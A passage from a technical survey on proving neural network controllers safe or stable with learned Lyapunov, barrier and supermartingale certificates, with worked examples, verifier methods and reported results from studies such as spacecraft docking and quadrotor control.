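Teuber and colleagues' method can prove a network safe without a filter, but only after an expert has proved a control envelope for the task. Another line of research automates that step too. A program trains the policy together with a certificate function, which assigns a number to every state. A verifier then tries to prove that the certificate function meets certain conditions at every state in a region. If the verifier succeeds, the policy and certificate function together form a proof-carrying policy.

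Certificate functions are much older than neural networks. Engineers used to build them by hand, often starting from a system's physical energy. Edwards and colleagues describe later methods that compute polynomial certificates by numerical optimization, but these methods need polynomial models, and numerical errors can make the certificates wrong. Neural certificates can take more varied shapes. In 2019, Chang, Roohi and Gao published Neural Lyapunov Control, a method that trains a policy and a neural Lyapunov function together and checks the result with a solver. Many later methods extend it.

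### The conditions and why they suffice

Let F(x) = f(x, π(x)) be the state that follows x in the closed loop. In discrete time, a barrier function B is at most 0 at every starting state, is positive at every unsafe state, and satisfies B(F(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0. The states with B(x) ≤ 0 therefore form an inductive invariant, so the system is safe by the same induction used for the braking car.

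A Lyapunov function V proves that the system converges to a target state x\*. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial, state the conditions with a box D around the target, a threshold ρ and a number κ between 0 and 1:

1. V(x\*) = 0, and V is positive at every other state in D.
2. If x is in D and V(x) < ρ, then F(x) is also in D, and V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

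Let S be the set of states in D with V(x) < ρ. By condition 2, a system that starts in S never leaves it, because each new state is in D and has V below ρ. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)<sup>t</sup> times its starting value, so it tends to 0. If V is continuous, the state then tends to x\*, the only place where V is 0. S is therefore part of the region of attraction, the set of states from which the system converges to the target.

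The threshold is needed because V rarely decreases everywhere in the box. Near a corner, the policy may be too weak to bring the state back. Li and colleagues warn that an attempt to prove the condition over the whole box is likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists.

For reach-avoid properties, *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, by Mandal, Amir and colleagues, combines the two ideas. It uses two thresholds, b < c, and a minimum decrease ε > 0:

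1. V(x) ≤ b at every starting state.
2. V(x) ≥ c at every unsafe state.
3. At every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ b, V(F(x)) ≤ V(x) − ε.

V must also have a lower bound m. Until the system reaches the goal, V never rises above b, so the system is never in an unsafe state. V can fall by ε at most (b − m)/ε times without dropping below m, so the system must reach the goal within that many steps. Condition 3 applies only outside the goal, so the proof doesn't cover what happens after the system gets there. The proof is enough for a manoeuvre that ends at the goal, such as docking.

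### A policy with limited force

Suppose the state is a single number x, the target is 0, and the next state is 1.1x + u, where u is the policy's action. Without control, x grows by 10% at every step. The policy clips x to the range from −1 to 1 and multiplies the result by −0.5, so u never exceeds 0.5 in size. This is a neural network with two ReLU units:

u = −0.5·ReLU(x + 1) + 0.5·ReLU(x − 1) + 0.5.

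The candidate Lyapunov function is V(x) = |x|. The closed loop is piecewise linear, and because it is symmetric about the origin, we need to check only positive states.

- For x between 0 and 1, u = −0.5x, and the next state is 0.6x. V falls by 40%.
- For x above 1, u = −0.5, and the next state is 1.1x − 0.5, which is positive. V changes by 0.1x − 0.5. This is negative below x = 5, zero at 5 and positive beyond it.

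So V falls whenever 0 < |x| < 5 and stops falling at |x| = 5. From x = 2, the system moves to 1.7, 1.37, 1.007 and 0.608, and after that x shrinks by 40% per step. From x = 5 it stays at 5, and from x = 6 it moves away to 6.1 and then 6.21. No other policy with the same force limit can widen this range, because at |x| = 5 the state grows by 0.5 per step, which the maximum force can only cancel.

The condition with a fixed κ holds over a slightly smaller range of x. For x above 1, V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) holds up to x = 0.5/(0.1 + κ), which is 4 for κ = 0.025. This limit approaches 5 as κ shrinks, but stays below 5 for any positive κ.

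A fixed κ also gives some protection against disturbances. If an outside push adds at most w to the state at each step, V(F(x)) is at most (1 − κ)V(x) + w, so the system can't leave the region V ≤ ρ if w is at most κρ. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this rule. In the example, κρ is 0.025 × 4 = 0.1, so repeated pushes of at most 0.1 can't drive the state out of the region V ≤ 4.

### The learner-verifier loop

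With one state variable and two ReLU units, we can guess the certificate and check it by hand. For larger systems, most methods use a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which comes from research on generating programs automatically:

1. Choose sample states from the region, and start from a rough policy, often one trained by reinforcement learning or taken from classical control theory.
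2. Train the policy and the certificate function to reduce a loss that adds up the violations of the conditions at the samples. For the decrease condition, a state x contributes ReLU(V(F(x)) − V(x) + ε), which is 0 if V falls by at least ε.
3. Ask a verifier for a state anywhere in the region that violates a condition.
4. If it finds one, add that state to the samples, usually with some of its neighbours, and return to step 2.
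5. If it proves that there is none, output the policy and the certificate.

A wrong guess in step 2 wastes time but never leads to a false certificate, because a sound verifier checks every candidate before it is accepted. Abate calls pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier unintuitive but says it works surprisingly well on many problems.

The loop may never end, though. If a producer asks for a decrease on all of 0 < |x| < 6 in the example above, the verifier might return x = 5.5, where the next state is 5.55. Retraining can't fix this within the force limit, so the producer has to shrink the region. Even when a solution exists, the loop can fail because counterexamples accumulate faster than training removes them. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that earlier methods therefore depended on carefully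 tuned starting policies.

The verifier also can't protect against a producer who gives it the wrong conditions to check. According to Li and colleagues, Neural Lyapunov Control and a 2024 successor both mishandled the requirement that the policy hold the system still at the target, so the target was not an equilibrium and the convergence guarantee was unsound.

### A spacecraft that has to dock

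Mandal and colleagues applied the loop to a policy first trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Two thrusters move a 12-kilogram spacecraft in a plane towards another spacecraft at the origin. The state is two coordinates and two velocities. The craft must reach a square with 0.7-metre sides around the origin. Its speed must stay below 0.2 metres per second plus a small allowance that grows with distance from the origin, which makes the limit about 0.22 at 10 metres. It must also stay within a metre of the square in which it starts.

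Before attempting any proof, they trained policies of various sizes with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and simulated each one 4,000 times. The policies learned to dock easily, but how often they stayed within the speed limit varied erratically with network size. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units docked in every run but stayed within the limit in only 5% of them. A network with two layers of 64 did both in every run, and one with two layers of 200 stayed within the limit in 92%. For the proofs, they chose a policy with two hidden layers of 20 units and a certificate function with two layers of 30, the smallest sizes for which the loop finished in a reasonable time. They used Marabou as the neural network verifier.

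Their first improvement is certificate filtering. A simple test can identify the goal and unsafe states, so a wrapper around the certificate network assigns them fixed values, −10 in the goal and 1.2 in unsafe states, and calls the network only for other states. Condition 2 then holds automatically. Condition 3 also becomes easier to satisfy, because a step into the goal counts as progress whatever value the untrained network would have given that state.

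The second improvement, composition, divides the journey into stages. The first policy brings the craft from a small square to the goal, and a certificate proves that it does. The next policy, with its own certificate, starts from a larger square and only has to reach the states that the first certificate covers. A simple switching rule chooses the policy for each stage, and the individual proofs combine into a proof for the whole journey.

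Mandal and colleagues made five attempts per task, allowing 12 hours per attempt. Without filtering, the loop succeeded in one of 25 attempts, for the smallest starting square. The table shows results with filtering, and its times include training and verification.

| Side of starting square (metres) | Stages | Successful attempts | Fastest (hours) | Mean (hours) | Slowest (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
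| 4 | 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 of 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 of 5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 14 | 3 | 5 of 5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 22 | 5 | 5 of 5 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 9.1 |

No single certificate succeeded for squares of 8 or 10 metres, so success at those sizes clearly depended on composing certificates. For a certificate with several stages, however, the reported times include only the fastest of the five attempts at each earlier stage, so the total computing time was several times higher.

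The guarantee of arrival is also weaker in practice than it sounds, because the minimum decrease ε was only 10<sup>−7</sup>. If V ranges from 1 down to −10, the proof allows up to 110 million steps, whereas the simulated policies of useful size docked in about 50 to 60 steps on average. Such a small margin also leaves little room for rounding errors in the verifier. The certified policy also differs from the one that reinforcement learning produced, because the loop retrains the policy together with the certificate, without using the original reward.

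### Bounding a condition over a whole region

Many recent methods use α,β-CROWN, a neural network verifier that computes approximate but guaranteed bounds and refines them where necessary, whereas Marabou looks for an exact answer. α,β-CROWN treats the whole condition, including the policy, the model and the certificate, as one function built from simple operations. Its core technique is linear bound propagation. For each nonlinear operation, the verifier finds one straight line above the function and another below it over the range of possible inputs. It then works backward from the output, substituting these lines until it has a linear bound in terms of the state alone. The extreme value of this bound over a box of states is easy to compute.

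For a ReLU unit whose input z ranges from l < 0 to h > 0, the upper bound on the output is the line h(z − l)/(h − l). The lower bound can be the line αz for any α between 0 and 1, and the verifier can adjust α to tighten the bound. If the input can't change sign, the unit is linear and needs no approximation.

In the clipped example, let the claim be that V(F(x)) ≤ 0.975·V(x) for every x from −4 to 4. Start with the half from 0 to 4:

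- The input of the first unit, x + 1, is always positive, so the unit's output is exactly x + 1.
- The input of the second unit, x − 1, ranges from −1 to 3. The upper line is 3(x − 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75x.
- Substituting both gives u ≤ −0.5x + 0.375x = −0.125x, so F(x) ≤ 0.975x.
- The second unit's output is at least 0, so F(x) ≥ 0.6x. F(x) is therefore never negative, and V(F(x)) = F(x).

This one calculation proves the claim for every number between 0 and 4. Ordinary interval arithmetic passes only a lowest and a highest value through each operation. It gives −2 ≤ F(x) ≤ 5.9 on the same range, which is useless here because it doesn't record that F(x) is small when x is small.

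Even with linear bounds, a single calculation for the whole range from −4 to 4 fails. Over that range, F(x) runs from −3.9 to 3.9, and the lowest straight line above |F(x)| is the constant 3.9, but the claim requires a bound close to 0 near x = 0. Branch-and-bound fixes this by splitting the box, bounding each part separately, and splitting further any part that remains unproved. Here, one split at 0 is enough.

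For larger problems, α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample by following the gradient of the violation from many starting points. If it finds none, it computes bounds for the whole box and then begins to split it. A common rule is to split along the variable that contributes most to the spread of the linear bound. The verifier can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It stops when it has proved every box, found a counterexample or run out of time. Splitting limits the method because cutting each of six variables into four parts already produces 4,096 boxes, and each further variable multiplies that number by four.

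### Certified training

A policy can satisfy its conditions and still be very slow to verify. Counterexample training removes violations at individual states but doesn't tighten the verifier's bounds, so the verifier may have to split the region into an enormous number of boxes. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts the bounds into the loss. For each box, the program computes a guaranteed upper bound on the violation anywhere inside it, and training pushes that bound below zero. Ordinary gradient descent can do this because the bound is a differentiable function of the network's weights.

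The samples are now boxes that together cover the region. After each pass through the data, the program halves every box where the bounds don't yet prove the condition. Another term in the loss rewards a large certified region. Without it, training could make V exceed the threshold almost everywhere, so that the condition applied to hardly any states. When training ends, α,β-CROWN verifies the result independently. It can start from the training boxes instead of one large box.

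The table compares this method with the previous leading one, a counterexample method that Lujie Yang, Hongkai Dai and colleagues published in 2024. The region columns give the volume of the certified region of attraction.

| System | State variables | Verification, counterexample training | Verification, certified training | The same, with boxes loaded | Region, counterexample training | Region, certified training |
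|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 239 | 505 |
| Path following, wide steering range | 2 | 39 s | 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 94 s | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 6.26 | 12.23 |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 1.1 h | 144 s | 49 s | 3.29 | 54.39 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, lidar only | 8 | 8.9 h | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 6.7 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |

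In the two sensor-only systems, half of the state variables are errors in the policy's estimate of the true state, so the proof covers a policy that doesn't observe the full state. This makes these two systems the more realistic cases.

Certified training takes the producer longer but shortens verification for the recipient. Training for the six-variable quadrotor took 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes, so the total time was slightly longer than with the older method. For the lidar version, the total fell from 9 hours to 2.8. The boxes from training are in effect part of the certificate. The recipient doesn't have to trust them if the checker confirms that they cover the region. Without them, the lidar proof didn't finish in 12 hours. The certificate is large, though, with 20 million boxes at the end of training. Of these, 6% still needed splitting, and the verifier processed 2.7 billion boxes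 in total. Li and colleagues' tutorial reports a smaller speed-up for the planar quadrotor, where verification was five times faster after certified training than after counterexample training.

The networks are tiny. Each hidden layer of a policy has eight units, and the quadrotor policies have only one hidden layer. For the quadrotors, V is a quadratic function with trained coefficients rather than a neural network, and its form guarantees that it is positive away from the target.

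The certified regions are also small. By volume, they cover about 1% of the box that Shi and colleagues considered for the six-variable quadrotor and about 0.1% for the lidar version. Most states in the original box therefore have no guarantee, although volume exaggerates the shortfall when there are many variables. Shrinking each side of a six-dimensional box to 46% of its length leaves only 1% of the volume.

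### Continuous time and more state variables, 2025 and 2026

Shi and colleagues' models move in steps of 0.05 or 0.01 seconds, and their proofs don't cover what happens between steps. The two-stage method that Li and colleagues published in 2025 works with the differential equations directly. V's rate of change must be negative wherever V lies between two thresholds, c₁ and c₂, and the motion must not carry the state outward at the faces of the box. Every run that starts with V below c₂ then eventually enters the smaller set where V is at most c₁ and stays there. The proof leaves out the inside of that set because a trained network is rarely exactly 0 at the target.

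The first stage of training estimates the region of attraction. In the cart-pole task (balancing a pole on a moving cart), this region filled less than 1% of the training box, so randomly chosen samples would almost all have missed it. The first stage therefore trains V to approach 1 at the edge of the region, following a theorem by Zubov, and uses V to pick samples from both sides of the edge. The second stage removes counterexamples. After the first stage alone, every simulated cart-pole run converged, but none of the trained policies passed formal verification. When training included both stages, all five policies passed.

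Verification in continuous time is much slower because the condition multiplies the gradient of V by the system's motion, and linear bounds on products are loose. In six settings with two state variables, α,β-CROWN needed 3 to 4 seconds each, while the older solver dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours. The cart-pole, with four variables, took α,β-CROWN 21 hours, and dReal returned no answer. For the planar quadrotor, with six variables, 58 hours of computation proved that the system can't leave a certain set, but didn't prove convergence.

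Other work from 2026 changes the property or the shape of the certificate to get further:

- Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, prove contraction, which means that any two runs of the system move closer together under a learned measure of distance. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, they obtained the policy, the measure and a verified ten-dimensional region in under ten minutes of training, not counting compilation. The method checks 2<sup>n</sup> corner cases for n variables, so 1,024 here and about a million for twenty variables.
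- *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) treats a six-variable planar quadrotor in a very light sideways wind. Its certificate is a control Lyapunov function, which shows that a suitable action exists in each state. As Abate explains, the system then typically has to find that action by solving an optimization problem during operation, so such a certificate doesn't vouch for a particular policy network.
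- *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks whose structure guarantees that V is positive away from the target, which leaves fewer conditions to verify. It can also enlarge the certified region after training without changing the networks, but it leaves systems with more variables to future work.

Certificates of this kind are now also used to test neural network verifiers in general. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a Lyapunov benchmark built with certified training.

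The largest system Li and colleagues attempted was a three-dimensional quadrotor with twelve state variables. More than a million simulated runs from inside the estimated region all converged. But even after prolonged counterexample training, a longer search often still found states where V did not decrease, so they did not prove that the policy converges from every state in the region, though it may well do so.

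## Certificates for environments with chance, from 2020

A Lyapunov or barrier function for a deterministic model must satisfy its conditions on every run. When the model includes chance, such as brakes that can fail at any step, a certificate requires only that a function of the state not rise on average, and it proves only that the probability of failure is below some number. The mathematics is easiest to follow in a model with finitely many states.

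### One step of averaging

Suppose a robot is working on a task. At each step it finishes with probability 0.09, fails with probability 0.01, and is still working with probability 0.9. In the list of numbers that certifies a finite model, "failed" gets 1, "finished" gets 0 and "working" gets some x, which must be at least its own expected next value:

x ≥ 0.9·x + 0.09·0 + 0.01·1.

- For x = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.1, so the certificate passes with nothing to spare.
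- For x = 0.12, it is 0.118, so the certificate passes.
- For x = 0.05, it is 0.055, so the checker rejects the certificate.

The true probability of failure is 0.1, because failure accounts for one tenth of the ways a run can end. An upper bound of 0.12 is therefore correct but loose, and a bound of 0.05 would have been false.

Induction on the number of steps shows why the test works. The probability of having failed after zero steps is 1 in the failed state and 0 elsewhere, so it is at most x in every state. Suppose the probability of failing within n steps is also at most x in every state. The probability of failing within n + 1 steps is the average of that probability over the next states, so it is at most the average of x over those states. The checker has confirmed that this average is at most x at the current state, so the bound holds for runs of any length. In the example, the probabilities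 of failing within one, two and three steps are 0.01, 0.019 and 0.0271, and they approach 0.1 without exceeding it.

If the policy isn't fixed, the checker can still test every action available in a state. If x is at least the expected next value for every action, it bounds the failure probability of every policy. If this holds for at least one action in each state, some policy meets the bound, and the recipient can get that policy from the certificate by picking such an action in each state.

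### Lower bounds and endless loops

A buyer may also want a guarantee that the robot finishes with at least a certain probability. One possible approach is to reverse the inequality. Let y be 1 at "finished", and require that everywhere else y is at most its expected next value. If y is 0 at "failed", the working state must satisfy y ≤ 0.9y + 0.09, so y can be as high as 0.9, the correct probability of finishing.

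But the reversed test also accepts a false certificate. The failed state leads only to itself, so any value there equals its expected next value. If a producer sets y = 1 at "failed", the working state can also take the value 1, since 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 1. The checker would then accept a proof that a robot with a 10% failure rate always finishes. Subtracting a failure bound from 1 doesn't work in general either, because a robot that waits forever neither fails nor finishes.

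*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, by Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, closes this gap with a ranking function. The function gives each state a second number r, which is 0 at the target. Everywhere else, r must be at least one more than the smallest r among the possible next states. A finite r proves that the target is reachable. For the failed state, r would have to be at least r + 1, so r must be infinite, and the rule then forces y to be 0. The working state gets r = 1 and keeps its bound of 0.9. This is enough in a finite model because a system that always has some chance of leaving a loop eventually leaves it.

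This is harder when a policy has a choice of actions, because one action could be used to justify y and another to justify r. The ranking function may therefore use only actions whose expected next value is at least y. For example, a state might have two actions, "wait", which changes nothing, and "go", which reaches the target with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails. The best possible success rate is 0.5. Without the restriction, "wait" would justify y = 1 because it keeps the value the same, and "go" would justify a finite r, even though no single policy does both. With the restriction, "go" doesn't qualify when y = 1, so r is infinite. If y is 0.5, "go" qualifies and the certificate is valid.

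The same pair of numbers can certify expected rewards and costs. For example, the robot's expected working time e must satisfy e ≥ 1 + 0.9e, which gives a bound of 10 steps. A ranking function is again needed to show that the run can end.

### A checker with its own proof

Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Storm, a widely used probabilistic model checker that computes such probabilities for finite models. Model checkers are large programs with bugs and rounding errors, so a separate program checks the certificates. Chatterjee and colleagues wrote the theory in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. They proved that the certificates are sound and used Isabelle/HOL to generate the checker from the verified definitions. Failed checks also led them to bugs while they were developing the new feature in Storm.

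Rounding was the main practical difficulty. Most model checkers start from a crude bound and improve it repeatedly. For the robot, the upper bound starts at 1 and falls to 0.91, then 0.829, and continues towards 0.1. In exact arithmetic, every number in this sequence is a valid certificate. But computers round each result, and close to 0.1 the rounding error can be larger than the improvement, which produces a number that narrowly fails the test. Chatterjee and colleagues tried always rounding in the safe direction, and also mixing each new value with the old one to smooth the sequence. They compared these variants with an exact method that uses fractions throughout.

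The exact method and the best approximate one together solved and certified 396 of 447 test problems within 15 minutes each. Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as an ordinary exact computation, and 1.5 to 4 times as long as an ordinary approximate one. The verified checker usually needed less than 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states, and much of that time was spent reading the files. For models with more than ten million states, producing the certificate usually exceeded the time limit.

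Storm translates the engineer's short description of the system into a list of states and transitions. The Isabelle proof doesn't cover that translation or the code that reads the files, and nobody has verified either. An error there would give a correct proof about the wrong model.

### Neural policies in finite models

None of those test problems involves a neural network, but a network adds little difficulty if the states are discrete. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, start from the initial state, compute the network's action probabilities there, and add every state those actions can lead to. They repeat this for each new state until no more appear. Each transition probability is the policy's probability of choosing the action times the model's probability of the outcome. If the policy climbs with probability 0.3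 and climbing leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, that transition has probability 0.06. The result is a finite chain, like the robot's, that Storm can analyse.

Since the method only queries the network, the network's size and structure hardly matter, but the number of states does. The largest model in the main experiments, a simplified version of the game *Crazy Climber*, had 40,960 reachable states and took 22 minutes, almost all of it spent building the chain.

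That game also shows the danger of simplifying a random policy. An earlier method, which considered only the policy's most probable action in each state, gave a collision probability of 0, but the probability was 1 when all the policy's possible actions were included. The property covers runs of unlimited length, so even a small chance of a bad action at each step can make a collision certain. In another test, with two moving obstacles and a limit of 100 steps, both calculations gave 0.84.

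### Neural policies with continuous states

No program can visit every state when states are real-valued. Bacci and Parker were among the first to verify neural policies probabilistically in this setting. In 2020 they published MOSAIC, a method for policies whose chosen actions may fail to take effect. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extended the approach to policies that choose their actions at random.

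The method divides the continuous states into finitely many regions with flat sides. For each region and action, an optimization program finds the lowest and highest output that the network can produce, and the method uses these to bound the action's probability. In one region, for example, a policy might brake with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. If the interval is too wide, the method splits the region and tries again. It also computes which regions each action can lead to. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a finite model with ranges in place of exact probabilities. The final calculation assumes the worst value in every range, so it gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure.

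Bacci and Parker tested policies with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. In the table, "widest range" is the limit above which the method splits a region, and "merging" means the method reuses an earlier region when a new one lies entirely inside it.

| Task | Steps covered | Shape of regions | Widest range | Merging | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, few starting states | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 1 |
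| Bouncing ball, many starting states | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball, many starting states | 20 | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | rectangles | 0.5 | no | 0.057 | 69 |

The second and third rows concern the same task and starting states. The policy is perfectly safe for 20 steps, but the analysis with rectangles could show only that it fails at most 63% of the time. A high bound from this method may therefore be due more to the regions it uses than to the policy.

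The short horizons are a more serious limitation. The method could typically cover at most six or seven steps in three hours, and most of that time went into building the finite model. Extending the horizon adds regions, and the errors from grouping states accumulate with each step. The robot's certificate had no such limit, because a single inequality covered all future steps. The next line of work extends that inequality to continuous states.

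### Ville's inequality

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never above its present value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a game that is fair or worse than fair. If the gambler can't go into debt, the quantity is also never negative, and a classical theorem applies. Ville's inequality states that for a nonnegative supermartingale X and any positive number λ,

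P(X ever reaches λ) ≤ E[X₀]/λ.

If the odds are never in a gambler's favor and the gambler can't go into debt, a gambler who starts with 1 coin has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100, however long they play and however they bet. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100 coins. The average outcome can't be more than the 1 coin at the start. If more than 1% of gamblers reached 100, their coins alone would bring the average above 1, since no one can finish below zero to offset them.

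The robot's certificate is a special case. Its value starts at 0.1 and reaches 1 only on failure, so the probability of failure is at most 0.1/1. The inequality also holds when the number of states is infinite.

### Reach-avoid supermartingales

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, turned this into a certificate for neural policies. Their certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale, proves that a system has a reach-avoid property with probability at least p. It is a continuous function V on states that meets four conditions:

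1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 at every starting state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
4. There is an ε > 0 such that, at every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V one step later is at most V − ε.

For p = 0.99, the threshold in conditions 3 and 4 is 100. Until a run reaches the target or V reaches 100, V behaves like the gambler's money. It starts at no more than 1, so the probability that it reaches 100 before the run reaches the target is at most 1%. Every unsafe state has a value of at least 100, so at most 1% of runs can enter the unsafe region before the target. V also loses at least ε per step on average and can't go below 0, so it takes at most 1/ε steps on average for the run to reach the target or V to reach 100. This means the other runs can't continue forever, so at least 99% of runs reach the target safely.

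In a small example of such a certificate, the state is a single number x and the next state is 0.5x + w, where w is a random push from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. Runs start between −1 and 1, the target is the range from −0.5 to 0.5, and states at a distance of 10 or more from zero are unsafe. The certificate is V(x) = x², which is at most 1 at the start and at least 100 in the unsafe region. Its expected next value is 0.25x² + 0.09. At the edge of the target, V is therefore expected to fall by 0.0975, from 0.25 to 0.1525, and the expected fall is larger further out. So the failure probability is at most 1%, which is a loose bound, and a run takes at most about ten steps on average to reach the target.

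The true probability is far smaller, since a single push from the starting range to the unsafe region would have to exceed 30 standard deviations. For the same policy and system, V(x) = x⁴ gives a better bound. It is still at most 1 at the start but at least 10,000 in the unsafe region, which lowers the bound on the probability of failure to 0.01%. However, the fall at the edge of the target shrinks to about 0.0005, so the bound on the average number of steps rises to about 1,800.

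For p = 1 the threshold would be infinite, so this type of certificate can't prove that a system avoids an unsafe region with probability 1. If there are no unsafe states, it can prove that the system reaches its target with probability 1. With no target and ε = 0, it becomes a stochastic barrier function, an older type of certificate that proves only safety.

### Covering every state with a grid

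Žikelić and colleagues represent both the policy and V as neural networks and train them in the same learner-verifier loop used for Lyapunov functions. Condition 1 holds by design because the last layer of V can only produce positive numbers. Interval arithmetic on small cells is enough to check conditions 2 and 3. Condition 4 is difficult to check because it concerns the average output of a neural network over random disturbances, at infinitely many states.

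The verifier tests a stricter form of condition 4, and only at the points of a grid. It relies on Lipschitz constants. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, moving its input by a distance τ changes its output by at most Lτ. Let L<sub>V</sub>, L<sub>f</sub> and L<sub>π</sub> be the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the model and the policy, and take a state within τ of some grid point.

- V differs by at most L<sub>V</sub>τ between the state and the grid point.
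- The policy's action differs by at most L<sub>π</sub>τ, so the next state differs by at most L<sub>f</sub>(1 + L<sub>π</sub>)τ.
- V at the next state therefore differs by at most L<sub>V</sub>L<sub>f</sub>(1 + L<sub>π</sub>)τ.

The sum of the two differences in V is at most Kτ, with K = L<sub>V</sub>(L<sub>f</sub>(L<sub>π</sub> + 1) + 1). If the expected value of V falls by more than Kτ at every grid point, it must also fall at every state in between. To bound the expected value, the verifier divides the disturbance's range into intervals, bounds V on each one, and weights each bound by the interval's probability.

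In the small example with V(x) = x², V changes by at most 20 per unit of distance between −10 and 10, and its expected next value changes by at most half that, so K is 30. The smallest expected decrease in V outside the target is 0.0975, so τ has to be below 0.00325, which requires about 3,000 grid points. At the same spacing, the grid would have more than 9 million points with two state variables and nearly 30 billion with three. A smaller Lipschitz constant allows a coarser grid, which is why the training loss penalizes networks whose outputs can change quickly.

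### What the experiments proved

Žikelić and colleagues tested three tasks: a linear system with two state variables and limited control force, an inverted pendulum with random disturbances, and a task in which an agent must reach a target without hitting either of two obstacles. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, larger than the networks in most of the deterministic proofs. The loop had three hours for each attempt. For comparison, they used an earlier certificate that proves only that the system reaches its target, then calculated the safety bound it implied.

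| Task | Proven success rate, reach-avoid certificate | Proven success rate, arrival certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | no certificate found |

These guarantees hold for runs of unlimited length, unlike those from the interval method. They are still weak for dangerous tasks, since a proven success rate of 90.4% allows almost one collision in ten runs. The true success rates may be much higher than the certificates prove, as in the example with x² and x⁴.

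A second experiment started from policies with only a fifth as much reinforcement learning. When the loop could train only the certificate, it failed on all three tasks. When it could also adjust the policy, it proved success rates of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. The linear system's rate is higher than the one proved for the better-trained policy, so the proven rate evidently depends a good deal on the particular search.

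Longer tasks make the problem of weak bounds worse. Mandal and colleagues could join several deterministic certificates without weakening the guarantee, but probabilities multiply, so five stages with a proven success rate of 95% each guarantee only 77% for the whole task. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues divide a complicated task into a graph of reach-avoid tasks, train a certified policy for each one as needed, and combine the policies. They tested this on a nine-room maze with random disturbances.

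To make the combined bounds useful, they also proved that the existing certificates guarantee more than the first analysis had shown. Where V is at most λ, a fall of ε is a fall of at least the fraction ε/λ. At each step, V therefore shrinks on average to at most g = 1 − ε/λ times its current value, until the run reaches the target or V reaches λ. If the system needs at least N steps to get from a starting state to an unsafe one, this shrinkage applies at least N times before a failure, and the bound on the probability of failure improves from 1/λ to g<sup>N</sup>/λ. The improvement requires no new conditions on V, but it is small if ε is small compared with λ, unless N is very large.

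### Requirements that never end

Reach-avoid properties cannot express requirements such as visiting the depot again and again. Streett automata are one type of automaton that can. A Streett automaton has pairs (A, B) of sets of states, and it accepts a run that satisfies every pair. A run satisfies a pair if it visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. If A contains every state and B is the depot, the run must keep returning to the depot forever. If A is a set of bad states and B is empty, the run may enter A finitely many times but must eventually stay out for good. Streett automata can express every ω-regular property.

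Abate, Giacobbe and Roy introduced a certificate for these pairs in 2024, the Streett supermartingale. It consists of a set I of states and a nonnegative function W on I. The system must start in I with probability 1 and never leave it. The conditions on W depend on where the system is:

- At states in A but not in B, the expected next value of W is at most W − ε.
- At states in neither set, it is at most W.
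- At states in B, W may rise by any amount.

W is never negative. On average, it falls by at least ε at each visit to A and can rise only at visits to B. After any visit to B, the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B is therefore at most W/ε, which is finite. So the system has zero probability of visiting A infinitely often but B only finitely often. If the automaton has several pairs, each one needs its own W.

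This certificate proves only that a requirement holds with probability 1. In 2025, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, and separately Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, published versions that prove lower bounds on the probability instead. W is hard to find for all of these certificates, because the existing methods solve constrained optimization problems that take too much computation when the state space is large or continuous.

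### Value functions as certificates

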